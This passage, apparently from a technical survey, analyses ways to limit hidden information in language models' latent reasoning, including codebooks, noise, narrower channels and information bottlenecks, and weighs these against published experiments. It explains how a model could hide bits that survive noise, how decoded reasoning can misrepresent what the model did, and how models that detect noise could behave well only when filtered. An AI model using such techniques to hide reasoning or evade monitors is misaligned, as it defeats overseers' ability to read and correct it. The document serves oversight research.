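Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR), by Chang, Liu and colleagues, gives the decoder a larger role. It first turns each written solution into an image of the text. An encoder from DeepSeek-OCR2, a system that reads text from images, compresses the image into a few vectors, and the filter rounds each vector to one of 10,000 entries, so each code carries at most 13.3 bits. The decoder from the same system learns to write out the original solution from the rounded vectors. The images are needed only to prepare the training data.

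Next, the team adds the codes to a language model's vocabulary and trains the model to answer a question by first generating a sequence of codes, with no written steps. The last stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. In this stage, the team also decodes the model's codes into text, gives the text and the question to a second, frozen model, and adds a reward if that model also finds the right answer.

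The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the reinforcement learning, with average lengths for the finished model:

| Model and test | Answer only | Written reasoning | Codes, before RL | Codes, after RL | Written tokens | Codes used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 27.4 | 83.1 | 47.4 | 62.2 | 119.8 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM-Hard | 9.2 | 52.3 | 13.7 | 19.3 | 189.4 | 7.0 |
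| Qwen3-4B, MultiArith | 86.3 | 98.5 | 96.1 | 97.8 | 57.6 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, MATH-500 | 20.8 | 29.2 | 29.4 | 34.0 | 324.5 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MATH-500 | 33.5 | 69.4 | 39.8 | 54.0 | 310.6 | 29.5 |

The written-reasoning models had no reinforcement learning, so it is fairer to compare them with the code-reasoning models before reinforcement learning. With the largest model, reasoning in codes then scores 35.7 points lower than written reasoning on GSM8K and 29.6 points lower on MATH-500. The scores are almost the same on easy problems, or with a small model that gains little from written reasoning. Reasoning in codes is about 18 times shorter on GSM8K.

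On GSM-Hard, which consists of GSM8K problems with much larger numbers, the codes keep only a small part of the benefit of written reasoning. One problem involves a tree that grows 2,256,855 lemons a year. A number that size takes 21 bits to specify, more than a single code can hold. The model can look up numbers in the question, but it has to carry new intermediate results itself, which may be why accuracy falls so far.

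Chang, Liu and colleagues use examples to show how well the text is recovered, and do not measure an error rate. In one problem, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week. The decoded solution correctly computes 3 × 60 = 180 and 180 × 3 = 540, but gives the distances in miles. In another, Eliza becomes "Ethan" and overtime pay becomes "extra comic pays", though the sums are right. Chang, Liu and colleagues consider these errors inconsequential because they leave the mathematics intact.

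That defense doesn't apply to the lemon problem. The tree costs $90 to plant, each lemon sells for $1.50, and the question is how many years it will take to make money. The decoded text multiplies 90 by 1.5 to get 135 and then multiplies by 12, which has nothing to do with the question. The model still gives the correct answer, one year. Either the decoder misread the codes or the model found the answer without them, and we can't tell which from the decoded text. In both cases, an overseer who relied on that text would be reading a solution that the model didn't follow.

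The extra reward for decodable codes is a good idea, and Qwen3-VL-4B scored higher on GSM8K with it (63.3%) than without it (59.6%). But the frozen model also receives the question and can sometimes solve the problem even when the explanation is garbled, so a high reward doesn't prove that the text is faithful. The decoder also stays fixed during reinforcement learning while the language model changes. If the model starts to use a code in a new way, the decoder will still translate it the old way, and only this indirect reward discourages such changes.

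### The cost of compression and the cost of rounding

These systems compress a long written solution into a few steps and restrict each step to entries in a codebook. Only the restriction acts as a filter, so an overseer deciding whether to add a codebook to a model that already reasons in a few vectors needs to know how much the restriction alone reduces performance.

One of DLR's ablations tests the effect of compression alone. Halving the font size in the images cut the average number of codes from 5.2 to 2.8 and lowered average accuracy on four arithmetic tests from 57.3% to 51.7%. With a different image encoder, the model used 31.4 codes but scored only 54.2%, so the quality of the encoding matters as well as its length.

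No experiment compares the same model trained with and without the rounding. The nearest comparison is with Render-of-Thought, an earlier method that also learns from images of written solutions but keeps its latent states continuous. DLR scored slightly higher with fewer steps. Using Qwen3-VL-4B, DLR before reinforcement learning averaged 57.3% on the four arithmetic tests, against 55.4% for Render-of-Thought with 32 vectors. On MATH-500 with the 8-billion-parameter model, DLR scored 39.8% with 27 codes, against 37.8% for Render-of-Thought with 64 vectors.

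There is no sign that rounding causes the large loss relative to written reasoning. Most of that loss probably comes from compression, which also affects continuous methods. The evidence is thin, because the two methods differ in more than the rounding and some continuous baselines are weak. Coconut, for example, scored 16.9% on GSM8K with Qwen3-4B in the same comparison, well below the 27.4% for answering directly.

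Ramji and colleagues' result also suggests that a short list of entries need not reduce accuracy much. On MATH-500, their Qwen models lost only 1 to 2 points, and the smallest model, Granite, gained 0.6. Adding entries helped up to about 64, then accuracy leveled off or fell slightly. The comparison is less clear on harder problems, such as those from the math competition AIME. Responses there averaged 3,438 tokens, at most 128 of which could be invented, so the model must have done much of its reasoning in ordinary text.

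All these models learned to use codes during training. Fitting a codebook to a finished Coconut model and rounding its states would probably reduce accuracy more, since such a model has never had to work from rounded states. Rounding takes little computation. Comparing a state of 4,096 numbers with 1,024 codebook entries takes about 4 million multiplications, a hundredth of what it takes to score a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

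### Lower precision is a much weaker filter

Developers often store a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. This also rounds the latent state, but it rounds each number separately, so a huge number of combinations remain possible. A latent state of 4,096 numbers at 4 bits each can still hold 16,384 bits, about as much as 1,638 steps with a codebook of 1,024 entries, which holds 10 bits per step.

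Between these extremes lies product quantization, which cuts the vector into $S$ segments and gives each segment its own codebook of $N$ entries. The capacity is then

$$
C = S \log_2 N
$$

The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model with 8.9 billion parameters whose codebooks have this structure. It divides a vector of 4,096 numbers into 32 segments, with 128 entries for each. The formula covers the other cases as well:

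| How the vector is rounded | Segments | Entries per segment | Bits per vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| One codebook | 1 | 1,024 | 10 |
| One larger codebook | 1 | 10,000 | 13.3 |
| Product quantization | 32 | 128 | 224 |
| 4-bit numbers | 4,096 | 16 | 16,384 |
| 16-bit numbers | 4,096 | 65,536 | 65,536 |

Kuratov and colleagues stored at most about 4,900 bits in a vector of 4,096 numbers, so storing each number in 4 bits may not reduce how much information a model can use. It would erase a message hidden in the smallest differences between numbers, like the faint noise in CycleGAN's maps. But a model trained at this low precision can use larger differences instead.

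### Mixing entries reopens the channel

Some systems have a codebook but never commit to a single entry. They give each entry a weight $\pi_k$, with the weights adding up to 1, and pass on the average:

$$
f_{\text{soft}}(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, c_k
$$

The list is finite but the set of possible averages is not, so the limit of $\log_2 K$ bits no longer applies.

In *Fast Thinking for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) insert a few dozen such averages at a single layer of a network as hints for solving a problem. Their codebook has 512 entries. Choosing one would convey 9 bits, but a mixture has 512 weights, 511 of which can vary freely. If the later layers could distinguish 16 levels in each of those 511, a single hint could carry up to 2,044 bits. The weights in the published formula don't depend on the problem, so the hints would be identical for every problem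 and carry no information about it. However, Zheng and colleagues plot weights that differ between problems, so the problem presumably affects them somehow.

The additional capacity didn't help much with hard mathematics. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the hints raised accuracy from 20.7% to 25.0%, while a version of the model that writes out its reasoning reached 50.0%. Increasing the codebook from 128 to 512 entries added 2 points, and increasing it further to 1,024 added none.

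NCP-ArchPreview also uses mixtures. It predicts a "concept" that summarizes the next four tokens, and each of the concept's 32 segments is a weighted average of 128 entries. A segment contains 128 numbers, and its weights can vary in 127 independent ways. The whole concept can therefore vary in 4,064 of its 4,096 dimensions, so the codebooks rule out almost none of the space. Using only the entry with the largest weight in each segment would restore a limit of 224 bits. Even then, the model would not be limited to the codes, because it adds the concept to its ordinary hidden states and has other connections that bypass the codebooks.

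Developers have a practical reason to prefer mixtures. Liu and colleagues used a weighted sum of codebook entries in ConceptLM because choosing a single entry would interrupt the training signal. The approach has since worked at scale in ConceptLM's successor, NCP-ArchPreview, which matched the final training loss of OLMo-3-7B, the open model it builds on, after 51.3% of the training data. At the end of the first training stage, NCP-ArchPreview scored 45.3% on GSM8K, against 39.3% for OLMo-3-7B. An overseer of a model that reasons with a codebook therefore has to ask whether the next step receives a single entry or a mixture.

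## Adding noise to latent states

A text paraphraser replaces the model's wording with a random one, so the original choice of words no longer affects the next step. The simplest imitation for a latent state $h$ is to add a random vector to it:

$$
f(h) = h + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)
$$

The filter adds a random error to each number in the state. It draws each error separately from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. It draws new errors at every step, so the model can't learn to subtract them.

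Adding noise to a latent state $h$ assumes that any nearby vector is a paraphrase of $h$. Unlike a text paraphraser, it doesn't distinguish meaning from wording. In the toy state (3, 0.7), the 3 is the number of times John cuts the grass, and the 0.7 can carry something else. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 might turn the 3 into 3.1 or 2.8, which still rounds to 3 about 99% of the time. The same noise destroys a message written in the second decimal place of the 0.7. But if the model encodes one hidden bit by choosing between 0.7 and −0.7, the noise flips that bit only about once in 4,000 times, far less often than the 1% of the time it changes the rounded value of the 3.

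### How many bits survive

Information theory has an exact formula for the capacity of a vector with Gaussian noise. Let $S$ be the signal power, which is the average squared size of each number in the state, and let $N = \sigma^2$ be the noise power. For $d$ numbers,

$$
C = \frac{d}{2} \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)
$$

The noisy number has a typical size of $\sqrt{S+N}$, and the noise blurs it over a range of about $\sqrt{N}$. Dividing the first by the second gives roughly the number of levels a reader can tell apart, and the base-2 logarithm of that is how many bits each number can carry.

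| Noise power relative to signal | Bits per number | Bits, 4,096 numbers | Bits, 768 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.3 | 13,636 | 2,557 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2,048 | 384 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 282 | 53 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 29 | 5.5 |

A latent state of 4,096 numbers can still carry 2,048 bits when the noise is as strong as the signal, about as much as 120 written tokens. Reducing that to the 16.6 bits of a single token takes noise with about 180 times the signal's power, which makes each number almost pure noise. A codebook of 1,024 entries limits the state to 10 bits and still gives the next step a noise-free vector.

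The formula gives the most that any code could carry, but a real model may use far less. The formula assumes that the signal's power is fixed. If the designer fixes $\sigma$ and then trains the model with the noise in place, the model can make its states ten times longer, which raises $S/N$ a hundredfold. The filter should therefore rescale every state to a standard length before adding noise. The limit applies to each state separately, so six states at 16.6 bits each can carry about 100 bits.

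### Repetition defeats noise

A sender who expects noise can repeat the message. Suppose a model hides one bit by adding a small amount to, or subtracting it from, each of 4,096 numbers in a pattern that a later step can detect. When that step sums the evidence, the 4,096 contributions add up while the random errors mostly cancel. The signal in the total grows by a factor of 4,096 and the noise by only $\sqrt{4{,}096} = 64$.

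A model can transmit one bit through strong noise, and one bit is enough to trigger an action at a later step. When the noise has as much power as the whole signal, a model that uses 1% of its signal power for the bit transmits it with an error rate below one in a billion. When the noise has 180 times the signal's power, a model that uses all its power for the bit still has an error rate below one in a million.

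Changes in accuracy under noise are weak evidence about deliberate hiding, because accuracy depends on the content that the model uses for ordinary problems. Training without noise does not push a model to make either that content or anything hidden robust to noise. The secret code in CycleGAN's maps was fragile for this reason. The HiDDeN networks trained with distortion and learned codes that survived it. A 2026 study of a small latent reasoner found that noise, forced decoding and directional projection all failed to remove a planted behavior.

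### Noise in Coconut's arithmetic

Wang, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning*, measured how noise affects a GPT-2 Coconut model on GSM8K. They blended each latent state with random noise at a ratio where 0.2 means 20% noise and 80% original state. To get varied answers, they also switched on dropout during the latent steps, setting randomly chosen numbers inside the network to zero. They drew five answers per problem and counted it as solved if any was correct.

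The average accuracy in the table comes from their count of correct answers among the five. The last column is the result of the capacity formula for 768 numbers, assuming that pure noise has the same power as the original states.

| Noise ratio | Any of five correct | Average accuracy | Capacity per state, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.2% | 31% | no limit from noise |
| 0.2 | 38.7% | 30% | 1,570 |
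| 0.4 | 34.8% | 25% | 653 |
| 0.6 | 20.3% | 11% | 204 |
| 0.8 | 15.6% | 7% | 34 |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 6% | 0 |

Noise greatly reduces the model's accuracy long before it makes the capacity of a state low. At a ratio of 0.6, the model has lost about two-thirds of its accuracy, yet a state could still carry up to 204 bits, or about 12 tokens' worth. No setting in the table both preserves arithmetic accuracy and limits a state to close to one token.

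Wang and colleagues take the 12.6% at pure noise as a sign that Coconut can solve some problems without its latent states. That is probably right, but allowing five attempts overstates the remaining ability. The average accuracy of 6% is close to the 7.7% that Aswal and colleagues measured after deleting Coconut's latent states, so pure noise harms accuracy about as much as deletion does.

At a ratio of 0.2, accuracy fell only slightly, but the most common of the five answers changed for 24% of problems. Some of those answers would have changed even without the noise, because dropout makes each run different.

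Wang and colleagues attribute the tolerance of weak noise to the shape of the latent states. Coconut's states score about 0.013 on a scale where 1 means the states spread evenly over all available dimensions. If all the signal lay in 20 of the 768 directions, and noise with the same total power were spread evenly over all 768, the signal would be about 38 times as strong as the noise in those 20. Noise shaped to match the states' spread would put more of its power in the useful directions, so it would reduce accuracy more for the same total power.

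### Why choosing a token removes small errors

In *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026) compared how noise affects written reasoning and Coconut, a latent reasoning method, using GPT-2 for both. Written reasoning's accuracy stayed flat while the noise was small, then dropped sharply. Coconut's accuracy on GSM8K fell steadily from the smallest noise level onward. Coconut held up better on ProsQA's search puzzles.

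Zou and colleagues' explanation is that choosing a token removes the error. Suppose the model scores "3" at 5.0 and "4" at 3.0, and noise changes the scores to 4.6 and 3.3. The model still picks "3", so the next step receives the same embedding as it would have without noise. They call noise of this size sub-decisional because it is too weak to change which token the model picks. If the noise stays sub-decisional at every step, the written reasoning does not change.

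How much noise the choice can absorb depends on the gap $\Delta$ between the two highest scores. If $p$ is the probability of the likeliest token, then

$$
\Delta \ge \ln\frac{p}{1-p}
$$

The gap is at least 4.6 when $p = 0.99$ and at least 0.4 when $p = 0.6$. Zou and colleagues decoded the latent states for one GSM8K problem, found values of $p$ between 0.2 and 0.5, and concluded that latent states have very little protection against noise. The formula doesn't support this conclusion, because its right-hand side is negative when $p$ is below 0.5 and so doesn't show whether the gap is large or small. Coconut also never chooses a token at these steps, so the gap describes a readout of the latent state, not the model's next input.

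Without a reset, errors pass from state to state. Let $E_k$ be the difference between the noisy and the clean state after step $k$, and let $L$ be the most by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. Each step stretches the old error by at most $L$ and adds fresh noise, whose expected squared length is $d\sigma^2$:

$$
\mathbb{E}\|E_k\|^2 \le L^2\, \mathbb{E}\|E_{k-1}\|^2 + d\sigma^2
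$$

Applying this $M$ times, starting with no error, gives

$$
\mathbb{E}\|E_M\|^2 \le d\sigma^2\, \frac{1 - L^{2M}}{1 - L^2}
$$

or $M d\sigma^2$ when $L = 1$. For Coconut's six latent states, the squared error can reach 1.3 times the noise of a single step if $L = 0.5$, 6 times if $L = 1$, and 103 times if $L = 1.5$.

Zou and colleagues state this result as an equation, but they prove only the upper limit shown here, which can't show that latent reasoning must lose precision. A network may shrink errors in the directions it uses, or learn to round its states internally. When $L$ is below 1, the total error never exceeds $d\sigma^2/(1-L^2)$, however many steps follow.

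Whether real models amplify or shrink their errors seems to depend on how they were trained. In *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026) tracked the six latent states of GPT-2 models on 8,792 GSM8K problems. The distance between consecutive states shrank in CODI but jumped at the third step in Coconut. They describe CODI as settling toward a stable region and Coconut as expanding. This is only indirect evidence about $L$, because a model's steps can grow longer without its errors growing. When they added noise to the input embeddings of further-trained versions of both models, Coconut's states moved further relative to their length, which they attribute at least partly to Coconut's states being shorter to begin with.

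The noise experiment favors written reasoning. Zou and colleagues add noise to the text model just before it scores the vocabulary, where choosing a token can remove it. In the latent model, the noise goes into the next input. The comparison fairly demonstrates the reset that comes from choosing a token, but it doesn't show that text models tolerate noise in general. Noise inside the layers would also enter the key-value cache, where choosing a token can't remove it.

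The steady decline they found on GSM8K looks inconsistent with the flat start in the test by Wang and colleagues, but the two experiments measure noise on different scales. One adds noise to the state, and the other replaces part of the state with noise. Counting a problem as solved if any of five answers is correct also hides small losses. Both experiments find that Coconut's arithmetic gets worse gradually, with no clearly safe amount of noise.

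The reset matters to an overseer because it removes hidden content along with error. Any message in the latent state that is too faint to change the chosen token disappears at that step. Noise alone also removes faint messages, but it leaves the useful content damaged.

Noise followed by rounding would come closer to a real paraphrase than either one alone. Suppose a codebook has several entries for "three cuts" that are 1 unit apart, and the entries for "four cuts" are 10 units away. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 will often move a state from one "three cuts" entry to another, but almost never to "four cuts". This would randomize the choice among synonyms while preserving the number. It works only if training places entries with the same meaning close together, which the usual codebook loss doesn't ensure.

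### Smooth codes and unused ones

The model in *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (Tu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) appears almost unaffected by noise. It is a version of Qwen3-8B trained to produce 64 latent states before it writes a program, in place of written reasoning that averages 385 tokens. For each number in a state, the model predicts a mean and a spread, then draws the number at random. Its reasoning therefore normally includes some randomness, and training also adds a little noise to the states it learns from.

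Tu and colleagues added further noise to the states while the model worked on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. At the highest noise level, the cosine similarity between the noisy and original states was only 0.116, nearly a right angle. The share of problems solved fell from 86.0% to 83.6%, a difference within the margin of error. But the share of programs that matched the original word for word fell from 97% at the lowest noise level to 28% at the highest. Tu and colleagues conclude that the latent states control which solution the model writes, not whether it finds one.

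If this is right, the model's latent encoding is smooth, with neighboring states leading to different programs that do the same job. Noise would then work much like a paraphraser. But a model that ignores its latent states would also be insensitive to noise, and the reported results make this hard to exclude. On HumanEval, ordinary fine-tuning without latent states scored 84.6% and the latent model scored 85.8%, so the latent states added little that noise could remove. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, ordinary fine-tuning scored 63.3% and the latent model 83.9%. A noise test on MBPP would show much more about what the latent states contribute.

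A noised state can also retain information when it is nearly orthogonal to the original. A cosine of 0.116 corresponds to noise with about 73 times the signal's power. If each state has 4,096 numbers, the capacity formula still allows 40 bits per state, or about 2,600 bits across all 64. Two unrelated random vectors of that dimension usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero, so a reader that knows the original direction can detect it easily.

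One way to tell a smooth code from an unused one is to swap latent states between questions. A model with a smooth code should fail, because the new states belong to a different problem, while a model that ignores its states should carry on as before. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, ran this test on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The table gives accuracy before and after the swap, and the share of answers that changed:

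| Model | Written reasoning | Answers changed | Coconut | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

Swapping the written reasoning lowered scores by 19 to 50 points, while swapping Coconut's five latent states lowered them by at most 3.4. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the latent states are mostly placeholders. That holds for these models on this exam, but Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned the models on ProntoQA's logic puzzles, which did little to train the latent states to carry anything useful for exam questions. On competition math, the models in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* lost about 40 points when they received latent states from another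 problem.

We can learn little from a noise test until swapping or deleting the latent states has shown that the model uses them. Aswal and colleagues deleted Coconut's latent states on ProsQA with almost no effect, which explains why adding noise to them did little harm. Zou and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that search problems tolerate small deviations better than arithmetic does.

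### Which latent states matter

An overseer might hope to add noise only where it does no harm. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* tests each of six latent states separately by setting it to zero, letting the model continue, and counting how often the final answer changes. On GSM8K, zeroing a single state changed 10% to 20% of answers or more in several models. On CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it mostly changed fewer than 10%.

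The effect varied across the six states, and in several models it was largest for the middle ones. Coconut was generally more sensitive than CODI, and larger models less sensitive than small ones. The changed answers include wrong ones that became right, so they overstate the loss of accuracy. Zeros might also disrupt the model just because they are unlike anything it normally receives. In a CODI model, however, the pattern across steps stayed much the same with five other replacements, including the average state and added noise, though the gentler replacements changed fewer answers.

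Coconut loses more than three-quarters of its correct answers on GSM8K when all its latent states are deleted, but deleting one has a much smaller effect. This suggests that the states are partly redundant, though each problem may instead depend on only one or two of them. Either way, an overseer can't identify a state that is safe to corrupt on every problem.

Adding noise at a single step could also fail to stop information from reaching later steps. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* measures how changing one state affects the probability of the correct answer at each later step. In written reasoning, most of the influence passes from one step to the next, but in latent reasoning much of it skips intermediate steps. In Coconut, it often goes directly from an early state to the last. A filter that adds noise only to the middle states would not disrupt the influence that skips them.

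The paper also tested stopping the latent reasoning early and asking for an answer. On CommonsenseQA, the first few states were enough for nearly all the questions a model could solve. On GSM8K, some models kept solving new problems up to the sixth state. An overseer therefore has the least room to add noise on arithmetic, because more of the states are needed.

### Setting the strength

Adding noise takes little compute, since it needs only one random number for each number in the state, but finding the right amount is harder. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They added noise throughout the layers while each model read a sentence, then asked an easy question about it. Mistral-Small-24B kept at least 95% accuracy up to a standard deviation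 of 0.004, and Seed-OSS-36B up to 0.27, nearly 70 times as much. These are ordinary text models and the noise isn't scaled to the size of their internal vectors, but the range shows that an amount chosen for one model can be far too small or far too large for another.

The same holds for latent reasoning. In *GTS*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) randomly perturbed latent reasoners to make them produce varied answers, in the hope that some would be better. They drew 32 versions of the latent reasoning for each GSM8K problem. They measured how far the model's predictions for the answer moved, and how much the best of the 32 versions improved the log-odds of the correct answer compared with no perturbation.

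| Perturbation | Coconut, movement | Coconut, best improvement | CODI, movement | CODI, best improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 10% of numbers | 0.05 | 1.09 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| Dropout, 50% of numbers | 0.28 | −0.87 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 1$ | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

Heavy dropout barely affected CODI, but it hurt Coconut so much that, on average, even the best of 32 attempts was worse than the undisturbed run. Gaussian noise worked reasonably well on some sets of arithmetic problems and badly on others. An overseer would have to choose the strength of the noise for each model and probably for each kind of task.

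Dropout is also a weak filter, even at rates that ruin the reasoning. If it erases a random half of the numbers in a state, the other half arrive intact, so a sender that spreads its message over the whole vector loses only about half the capacity. A state of 4,096 16-bit numbers could still hold up to 32,768 bits.

*GTS* replaces fixed noise with a small network that takes each latent state and outputs a shift and an amount of noise for it. The reasoning model stays frozen while the network learns by trial and error which perturbations lead to correct answers. The best improvement rose to 1.84 for Coconut and 1.15 for CODI, and the states moved less than they did under Gaussian noise. The ratio of noise to shift varied from step to step and differed between the two models. An overseer could use this design to concentrate noise where it does little harm to the model's performance. But Wang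 and colleagues' training doesn't reward the network for disturbing hidden content, and the network would learn to preserve any that helped the model answer correctly.

### Models that notice the noise

Noise may also reveal to a model that someone is filtering or testing it. In their main experiment, Fornasiere and colleagues showed each model two sentences, added noise to its internal vectors while it read one of them, and asked which sentence was affected. With strong enough noise, all eight models answered correctly at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%. They could do this at noise levels that barely affected their answers to easy questions about the text. For most of the models, Fornasiere and colleagues also ruled out the simple explanation that the noise just made the sentence seem less probable.

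The models could often detect noise without a second sentence for comparison. With no disturbance applied, no model reported one more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest noise tested, most reported one at least 95.9% of the time. Most could also learn from a few labeled examples to tell Gaussian noise from dropout. Olmo3.1-32B, the only model with public checkpoints from each stage of training, could already locate a disturbance at above-chance rates before any fine-tuning.

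These models were answering direct questions about noise in their own processing, and none of them reasons in latent states. Noticing the noise doesn't let a model remove it, since the errors are still random. But a model that can tell when the noise is on could behave well only then, or repeat its hidden message only when it needs to. Fornasiere and colleagues raise a similar concern about dropout. Developers often use it in training and switch it off afterward, so a model that detects it could infer that it is in training. An overseer who uses noise as a filter should therefore apply it at the same strength in training, testing and deployment, and accept the loss of accuracy in all three.

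## Narrowing the channel between reasoning steps

Noise added to a latent state ruins a model's arithmetic long before it limits the state to a few bits, mainly because each state contains so many numbers. A developer can instead narrow the channel by using fewer numbers per state, allowing fewer latent steps, or adding a training penalty that grows with the information a state carries.

### Fewer numbers in each state

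The simplest narrow channel consists of two matrices. One, $A$, compresses the latent state $h$ to $m$ numbers, and the other, $B$, expands them to full length for the next step:

$$
f(h) = B(Ah + \varepsilon)
$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ is necessary because an exact number could hold a long message in its later digits. If the signal has 100 times the power of the noise, each number carries at most 3.3 bits, so five numbers carry at most 16.6, as much as one written token. Each of the five has a typical error of 10%, whereas a full-length state would have to be almost pure noise to carry no more than that many bits. Like any noise filter, this one has to hold the numbers to a fixed size.

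Five numbers may be too few for a model to reason with. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a much milder limit in *Beyond Dense States*, using a system called LSTR. At each latent step, LSTR picks 128 directions from a learned list of 32,768 and adds them with different strengths. The choice of directions alone can carry about 1,200 bits. LSTR also has a skip path, a full-width matrix that connects each state to the next without this limit.

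On four sets of arithmetic problems, a one-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 48.4% accuracy with both paths and 47.3% when trained without the skip path, although it lost 5 points on GSM8K. Limiting the channel to the 128 directions therefore lowered average accuracy only slightly, but the limit barely constrains the model when the skip path is available. In the model with both paths, switching off the 128 directions lowered GSM8K accuracy from 40.2% to 35.2%, and switching off the skip path lowered it to 0.3%.

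### Fewer latent steps

CoLaR, short for Compressed Latent Reasoning, packs several written tokens into each latent state. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think Silently, Think Fast*, build the training targets by adding up the embeddings of $c$ consecutive tokens from a written solution:

$$
z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}} \sum_{j=1}^{c} e(x_j)
$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{c}$ keeps the numbers in the sum about as large as those in an ordinary embedding. During training, $c$ varies at random from 1 to 5, and at test time the user chooses its value. A small extra network predicts a mean and a spread for each number in the next state, then samples the state using those values. The model also learns to predict one randomly chosen token from each group.

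One problem was to find the cost of 5 spoons when 7 cost $21. With $c = 2$, the model produced seven latent states, and their closest tokens spelled out 21 / 7 = 3 and 5 × 3 = 15. With $c = 5$, it produced only three states.

The table shows accuracy in percent for the same one-billion-parameter Llama model, along with the average number of reasoning steps:

| Reasoning | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | SVAMP | MultiArith | Average | Steps |
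|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 49.4 | 11.9 | 59.8 | 93.2 | 53.6 | 21.4 |
| CoLaR, $c = 2$ | 40.1 | 9.1 | 54.9 | 91.3 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| CoLaR, $c = 5$ | 26.8 | 5.9 | 48.4 | 86.4 | 41.7 | 4.6 |
| Coconut | 23.1 | 5.5 | 40.7 | 41.1 | 27.6 | 6.0 |

Halving the number of steps lowers average accuracy by about 5 points, and cutting them to about a fifth lowers it by 12 points. The loss is small on MultiArith's easy problems but large on GSM8K, where $c = 5$ removes nearly half the correct answers. It is larger on competition math, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 23.5% on the MATH dataset with 209 written tokens but 8.9% with 57 latent states.

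Reinforcement learning recovered some of this loss. Tan and colleagues rewarded correct answers in a way that favored short chains, and the score on MATH rose to 14.3% with only 10 states. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 52.4% on MATH-500 with 18 states, compared with 54.6% with 168 written tokens. This would be a very efficient way to narrow the channel if the model really reasons in those 18 states. Deleting or swapping them would show whether it does. On grade-school problems, *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) found that reinforcement learning did not help CoLaR. Reinforcement learning also requires a more random version of CoLaR, which averaged only 38.7% in that test before the training.

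Other methods lose less accuracy for the same compression, so CoLaR's results overstate how much accuracy must be lost. *RuPLaR* (2026) also packs two tokens into each state, and averaged 52.3% accuracy with 8.1 steps. *ReGuLaR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns an image of each written sentence into the target for one latent state. It averaged 45.6% with 3.0 steps, which is higher accuracy in fewer steps than CoLaR at $c = 5$.

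Fewer steps do not necessarily mean fewer bits. If each of CoLaR's 4.6 states were an exact sum of five token embeddings, it could carry at most 78 bits (85 for the five tokens, minus 7 because the sum loses their order). Together the states would carry at most about 360 bits, the same as 21 written tokens. But the model can output any vector, and Kuratov and colleagues stored about 2,100 bits in one vector for this Llama model, so 4.6 vectors might hold nearly 10,000. *LaME* (2026), a method for encoding text and images, treats a fixed number of latent tokens as a hard limit on capacity. That limits the number of vectors, but an overseer also needs a limit on the bits in each one.

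### A penalty on information

The information bottleneck puts a price on the bits themselves. Let $X$ be everything the model has to work with at a given step, $Z$ the latent state it produces, and $Y$ the correct answer. Training then tries to maximize

$$
I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(Z;X)
$$

The first term measures how much information the state carries about the answer. The second measures how much it carries about the input, and the weight $\beta$ sets the penalty per bit. *Reasoning as Compression* (2026) suggests changing the first term to count only the information about the answer that the reasoning adds beyond the question, since the model can still read the question when it answers.

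These quantities are too hard to compute for a large network. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced them with bounds that a network can learn from. An encoder outputs a probability distribution $p(z \mid x)$, usually a mean and a spread for each number, and draws the state from it. A decoder $q$ predicts the answer from the state. The training loss is

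$$
L = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y \mid z)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\Big]
$$

where $r$ is a reference distribution that doesn't depend on the problem, usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A variational autoencoder, or VAE, has the same kind of loss, but its decoder rebuilds the input instead of predicting an answer.

The KL term measures how far the model's choice of state departs from the reference. If the model drew every state from $r$ regardless of the problem, the term would be zero and the state would reveal nothing. To send information, the model has to favor some states for some problems, and each bit it sends this way adds at least one bit to the average KL term:

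$$
\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\Big] \;\ge\; I(Z;X)
$$

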